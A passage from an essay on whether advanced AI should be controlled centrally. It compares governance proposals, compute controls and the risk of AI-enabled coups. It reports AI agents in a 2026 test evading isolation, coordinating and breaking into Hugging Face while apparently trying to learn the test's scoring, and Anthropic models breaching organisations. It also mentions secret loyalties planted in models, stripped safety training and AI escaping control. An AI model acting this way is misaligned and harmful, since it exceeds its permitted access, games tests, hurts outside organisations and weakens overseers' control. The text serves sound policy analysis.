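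Governments can change some of these properties. They can make a germ less dangerous by paying for filters and vaccine factories, or make weapons work easier to detect by requiring every DNA company to keep records of its orders. New inventions can have the opposite effect. Machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench would let a buyer avoid the companies that now screen orders, unless manufacturers built in the same checks.

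## Should advanced AI be controlled from one centre?

Some developers of advanced artificial intelligence now apply the race thesis to their own work. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, took the theme of *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence". He writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power", and that nobody knows whether its institutions are mature enough to use it. He is describing AI systems that are smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, work on their own for weeks, and run as millions of copies, each perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. In January 2026 he thought they might be only a year or two away, but could also be much further off.

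*Policy on the AI Exponential* deals with the governance half of the thesis and compares legislators to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. According to the paper, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years, which is as long as Congress can take to pass one law.

A central authority that held the world's atomic bombs would hope never to use them, but one that held the most advanced AI would use it every day and might become far stronger than everyone it governed. The AI might also pursue goals that its makers did not intend, so the authority could lose control of it.

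In January 2026 Amodei called even a substantial slowdown untenable, because authoritarian countries would carry on regardless. But in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asked companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety research could catch up. He did so because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, though in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

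Amodei sells the technology he warns about, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* pointed out that his company was preparing to go public. Rules that Anthropic already follows would cost its rivals more than they cost Anthropic. But people with no commercial interest in such rules make the same argument.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to March 2026. They found 209 conclusions about whether AI threatens human existence, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The claim that technology outpaces human oversight supported pessimistic conclusions in 11 chains of reasoning, while 14 chains relied on the idea of a superintelligence whose goals leave no place for humans.

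Two-thirds of the underlying disagreements between optimists and pessimists were about causes or forecasts, and only about 11 per cent were about values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, which is the second step of the race thesis, and about whether people could recover from a failure. The guests of one podcast are not a representative sample of experts, and the number of people who repeat an argument does not make it true. Still, the result suggests that new evidence could change some minds.

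### What could an authority count?

Inspectors could control nuclear weapons partly because they could count centrifuges and reactors. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that specialised computer chips could play a similar role for AI. Training a leading model takes many thousands of these chips, in data centres that are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Suppliers can refuse to sell the chips, and very few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

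Chips are a less reliable point of control than enriched uranium, because programmers keep finding ways to do more with fewer of them. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, developers held to a fixed limit on computation could, after two years, train models that would originally have needed eight times as much. A finished model is also a file, so thieves can copy it without the chips that trained it, although they need some chips to run it.

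### Five ways to hold control

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to be able to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humanity in every strategically important way, to cause human extinction by default if companies build it soon. Governments would first create an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt development, and then use it until researchers had good reason to think they could continue safely, which might take decades.

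Later in 2025, MIRI researchers drafted an international agreement of this kind, which the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Members would move any group of more than 16 leading chips to monitored sites, and they would restrict research into more efficient methods because it would undermine the limit. If a country refused to join, members could cut off its supply of chips and, as a last resort, sabotage its data centres.

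A ban would need a much smaller organisation than one that built and ran AI for the whole world. But 16 such chips cost about half a million dollars, which universities and small companies can afford, so inspectors would have to monitor them as well as a few very large companies. The leading country would give up more than the others, and all of them would give up benefits such as new medicines.

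Leopold Aschenbrenner, who helped develop the growth model in *Existential Risk and Growth*, predicted instead in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would take over the development of superintelligence, much as it had built the atomic bomb. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the atomic bomb project. American officials would control and check the work, and other countries would have to trust them. This would make one state dominant and give rivals a reason to catch up or strike before the project succeeded. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of war, loss of control and lasting tyranny under such a project as high, but rate the risk of misuse as low because one project could guard its models closely. The ratings are their own judgments, and both writers favour a halt.

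A joint international project might reassure more countries. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would do all the most advanced AI research in one secure organisation while its member states banned such research everywhere else. In 1946 American planners wanted a similar body to own dangerous atomic plants. Members would not need to guess what happened inside the consortium, since their own scientists would work there. But the 1946 planners relied on a year's warning if a country seized an atomic plant, whereas a member that stole a copy of the consortium's best model could use it almost at once.

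Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe an arrangement without a central body in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain dominance through it, starting with spies and cyberattacks and perhaps ending with missile strikes on data centres. If every government expects this, none has much reason to race ahead. The three writers call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction and think it already exists.

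Their comparison with nuclear deterrence overstates how well the threat of sabotage deters. Suppose a government would gain G from dominance, would lose a data centre worth L to successful sabotage, and faces a probability r that sabotage succeeds. Racing is worthwhile if (1 − r)G is greater than rL. If dominance is worth ten times as much as the data centre, the chance of successful sabotage must exceed 91 per cent to deter the government. In the earlier example of nuclear deterrence, a 0.1 per cent chance of retaliation was enough. Sabotage may still be useful even if it deters no one, since each success delays the project. Barnett and Scher also point out that projects would need enough security to keep out terrorists, but not enough to keep out rival governments.

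Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chip-making machines and deny them to adversaries. Members would coordinate their safety rules, but each would keep full authority over its own affairs. At home, a regulator like the US Federal Aviation Administration could block a model that failed tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. Other countries could join by accepting the coalition's standards.

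The coalition spreads control among its members but uses their combined power against outsiders. In September Amodei also proposed trying to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. China would find this hard to accept, because it would be negotiating a slowdown with countries that were trying to keep it behind. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American hegemony.

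### A common speed limit with many developers

*AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes another arrangement, called Plan A. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Governments deliberately enter "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can destroy the other's computing capacity. Larsen and colleagues recommend the plan but do not predict that governments will adopt it, and in their scenario it succeeds only just in time.

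They chose this combination because they fear two disasters. One is that AI escapes control and kills everyone. The other is that AI obeys its makers, so that a handful of people command the world's only superintelligent systems for several months and could use them to take power. A single project might reduce the first danger by ending the race, but it would increase the second.

Plan A would centralise control over the speed of AI development, but not over the work itself or enforcement. Governments would set a common speed limit that no company or country could lawfully exceed, while development would be spread more widely than it is today. To enforce the limit, each great power would rely on its ability to wreck the other's data centres rather than on a world police force. The result resembles Deudney's order of states that restrain one another, with sabotage as the final sanction.

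Making research public would let outsiders notice a dangerous experiment early and stop any company from building a secret lead. It would also give the latest methods to anyone with hidden chips, so the plan depends heavily on governments finding those chips.

If the agreement collapsed, having dozens of companies at the frontier would be dangerous because of the unilateralist's curse. If each company had the same 5 per cent chance of error as before, the chance that at least one wrongly went ahead would be about 14 per cent with three companies and 79 per cent with thirty. Plan A is safer than a few secret projects only as long as the others can see such a mistake coming and stop it.

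| Proposal | Who holds control | Who verifies | What happens to a state that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt | Member states, led by the United States and China | Inspectors and intelligence services | Loses chips, and may face sabotage |
| National project | The American government | American officials | Falls behind a dominant power |
| Joint project | A consortium of states | Members' scientists inside it | Members try to stop its research |
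| Threat of sabotage | Each great power | Rival intelligence services | Rivals sabotage its projects |
| Amodei's coalition | Democracies that remain sovereign | Regulators and outside evaluators | Gets no advanced chips |
| Plan A | Governments set the pace and dozens of companies build | Anyone who can read the research, and governments | Rivals can destroy its computing capacity |

Every proposal to restrain an unwilling great power ends in some kind of coercion. A small country without chip factories would probably have to comply. But China and Russia have nuclear weapons, so an attack on their data centres could start the kind of war that central control is meant to prevent.

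### The case against a single project

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), written for the Oxford research organisation Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively conclude that a single national project would be a mistake. They accept that a merger would end the race between Western companies, but China might treat the merger as the start of a military programme and speed up its own work. The government could protect one project better than companies protect several, but spies would also try harder to get into it. Neither consideration clearly favours a merger, so they give the most weight to the risk that a single project would concentrate power.

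Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar explained that danger more fully in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize a country have always needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and many of them may refuse. AI systems could replace them. A head of government might use a military AI that obeyed only him to arrest his opponents, or an engineer might give a widely used system a secret loyalty that activated years later. The leaders of an AI project might also keep the best systems for themselves and use them to plan a takeover that nobody else could foresee.

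Amodei shares this fear. He writes that trained soldiers are more likely than a fleet of autonomous drones to reject an unlawful order, and he wants courts or a legal panel to be able to switch such weapons off. He thinks neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of advanced AI. A ruler who corrupted one of several independent projects would still face opponents with comparable systems, but if there were only one project, those opponents would have only the AI its leaders let them use.

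Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the best-known argument for stronger global governance, but he has not recommended a state monopoly for AI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he considers letting private companies develop the most capable systems under their host country's regulation, while people and governments everywhere buy shares in them. A government that expected to profit from another country's success would have less reason to start a rival project or sabotage the leading one. Company law and stock markets already exist, so such a scheme could begin sooner than a new world body.

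Shares give their owners money and some votes, but no military power. In a crisis, the host government could take over the company or freeze foreigners' shares. Western governments froze roughly 300 billion dollars of Russia's reserves in 2022, and China would take this into account before relying on shares in an American company. Open investment therefore suits countries that fear missing out on the profits of AI better than it suits countries that fear an attack.

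Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that such measures are needed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change factories because owners had to reorganise the work. They expect society to have similar time to adjust. They oppose keeping advanced AI in a few hands because everybody would then depend on the same few systems, and one flaw could harm everyone who depended on them. The restrictions would also become harder to enforce as training got cheaper. They prefer resilience, such as repairing software faster and screening DNA orders, which overlaps with Buterin's defensive acceleration.

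Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about restrictions is stronger than their argument about time. Businesses may take decades to reorganise, but attackers and companies that use AI to improve AI do not have to wait for them. If Amodei is right that progress has accelerated sharply since the summer of 2026, resilience may also have to improve much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

Control over chips could itself become a source of power. Sastry and colleagues warn that whoever could cut off computing power might use that control to spy on companies or exclude political opponents. They recommend limiting controls to the largest users, and they discuss technical locks through which several parties would jointly approve the riskiest training runs. Like independent bodies that might approve each use of a surveillance system, such a lock would fail as a safeguard if one government controlled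 every approval.

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp drew on the history of international bodies. They found that a single institution would have more political weight than several small ones, spare poorer countries the expense of attending many meetings, and prevent governments from choosing the forum with the weakest rules. But they also found that a central institution is slow to create and change. It can also be brittle, because if powerful members capture it or its rules become outdated, no other body is ready to take over. Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation.

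Slowness is particularly harmful in a field that changes within months. The members of the World Trade Organization began a round of negotiations in 2001 and never completed it. A simple ban on large training runs would need revising less often than detailed safety standards, although the participating countries would have to keep lowering the limit as methods improved. Slowness is therefore a stronger argument against a global AI regulator than against the halt MIRI proposes.

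### Why more developers may not be safer

Competition gives each developer a reason to cut corners on safety. A company that spends six extra months on testing may lose customers to one that does not. Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in them. This may well happen, but the evidence comes from Anthropic, which also accelerates the race by staying near the front. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that other companies then copy Anthropic's racing as well as its safety practices, and that even those practices are far from adequate.

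Released models are a more permanent problem because companies cannot recall them. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who downloads the weights can keep and alter the model. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than 200 dollars. As with the unilateralist's curse, the least cautious company able to build a dangerous model decides for everyone whether it becomes public.

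Publishing a model's weights also supports pluralism, because outside researchers can examine the model and a small country can run it without permission from an American company. These advantages probably outweigh the dangers if the model can do little harm. They would not if it could guide a novice through making a contagious germ, because people can copy the model in minutes, while defenders might need years to prepare.

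Pluralists also assume that independent powers check one another, which may not hold if the powers are AI systems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, quotes Amodei's argument that companies train their systems in similar ways, so the systems could all go wrong together. Many products may also be built on the same few models. Mowshowitz adds that people restrain one another partly because each person is in only one place, ages and dies, while an AI system can run as many copies as its hardware allows. Ten companies with similar systems may therefore provide much less protection than ten governments.

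This objection applies more to AI systems that guard against other AI systems than to the people and institutions around them. Ten companies still have different employees and customers and face different courts, any of which might expose a fault. A single project would also train its systems in one way, so it would have the same weakness and lack those checks.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Events in July 2026 gave both sides some evidence. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from one another. About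 700 joined the attack. METR thought these agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

The attack is good evidence against relying on the promises of a few careful developers. OpenAI had more money and expertise than almost any other company, yet it could not keep its agents inside a test. According to its own report, OpenAI did not find that its agents were probably responsible until four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Anthropic had a similar problem, disclosing at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

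The attack did little damage and does not show that the agents could have caused a catastrophe. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's equipment and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His forecast depends on agents becoming more capable while staying as poorly controlled.

The Hugging Face incident supports giving outsiders the power to inspect developers, whether there are three developers or thirty. It does not show that having more developers would be safer. Thirty companies running such tests would have more chances to make the same mistake, and many would have smaller security teams. The incident does not favour a single government project either. Hugging Face was free to publish what had happened, and METR could report on a company it did not belong to. If a secret state programme had attacked the same target, officials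 might have classified the evidence.

### What exists so far

No international body controls advanced AI. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to disclose their safety procedures, and the European Union's AI Act requires them to assess and reduce serious risks. These laws can apply to companies that do business in those places, but they can't restrain another government's military programme.

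At first, the American government rejected the call to slow down. Alberto reports that Donald Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins". But on 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

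During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the United States and China also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, which American officials call the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Chinese officials call the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". If one country's AI agents accidentally attacked the other's computers, the channel might prevent a misunderstanding like the one over the Norwegian rocket in 1995, but it does not limit what either country may build.

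The United Nations has done less. Amodei and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, briefed the Security Council on 23 September, but the briefing created no obligations, and the United States and China could each veto any binding resolution. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, which can assess evidence but cannot regulate.

Outside inspection has advanced furthest at the AI companies. In September Anthropic promised to admit independent evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do so too. By November Amodei had reported that the evaluators had started work at Anthropic. Mowshowitz welcomes this but says that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that risk reports will restrain a company that wants to evade the rules, unless someone independent decides what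 the reports must contain.

Amodei now wants Congress to make such evaluators compulsory. He also proposes mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, as well as limits on how far AI may improve itself without human involvement and rules on the overall pace of progress. Such a law would move the final decision about a dangerous model from its developer to the American government. It would bind the American companies that lead the field, but Chinese developers would remain under their own government unless the two countries agreed on common limits and a way to verify compliance.
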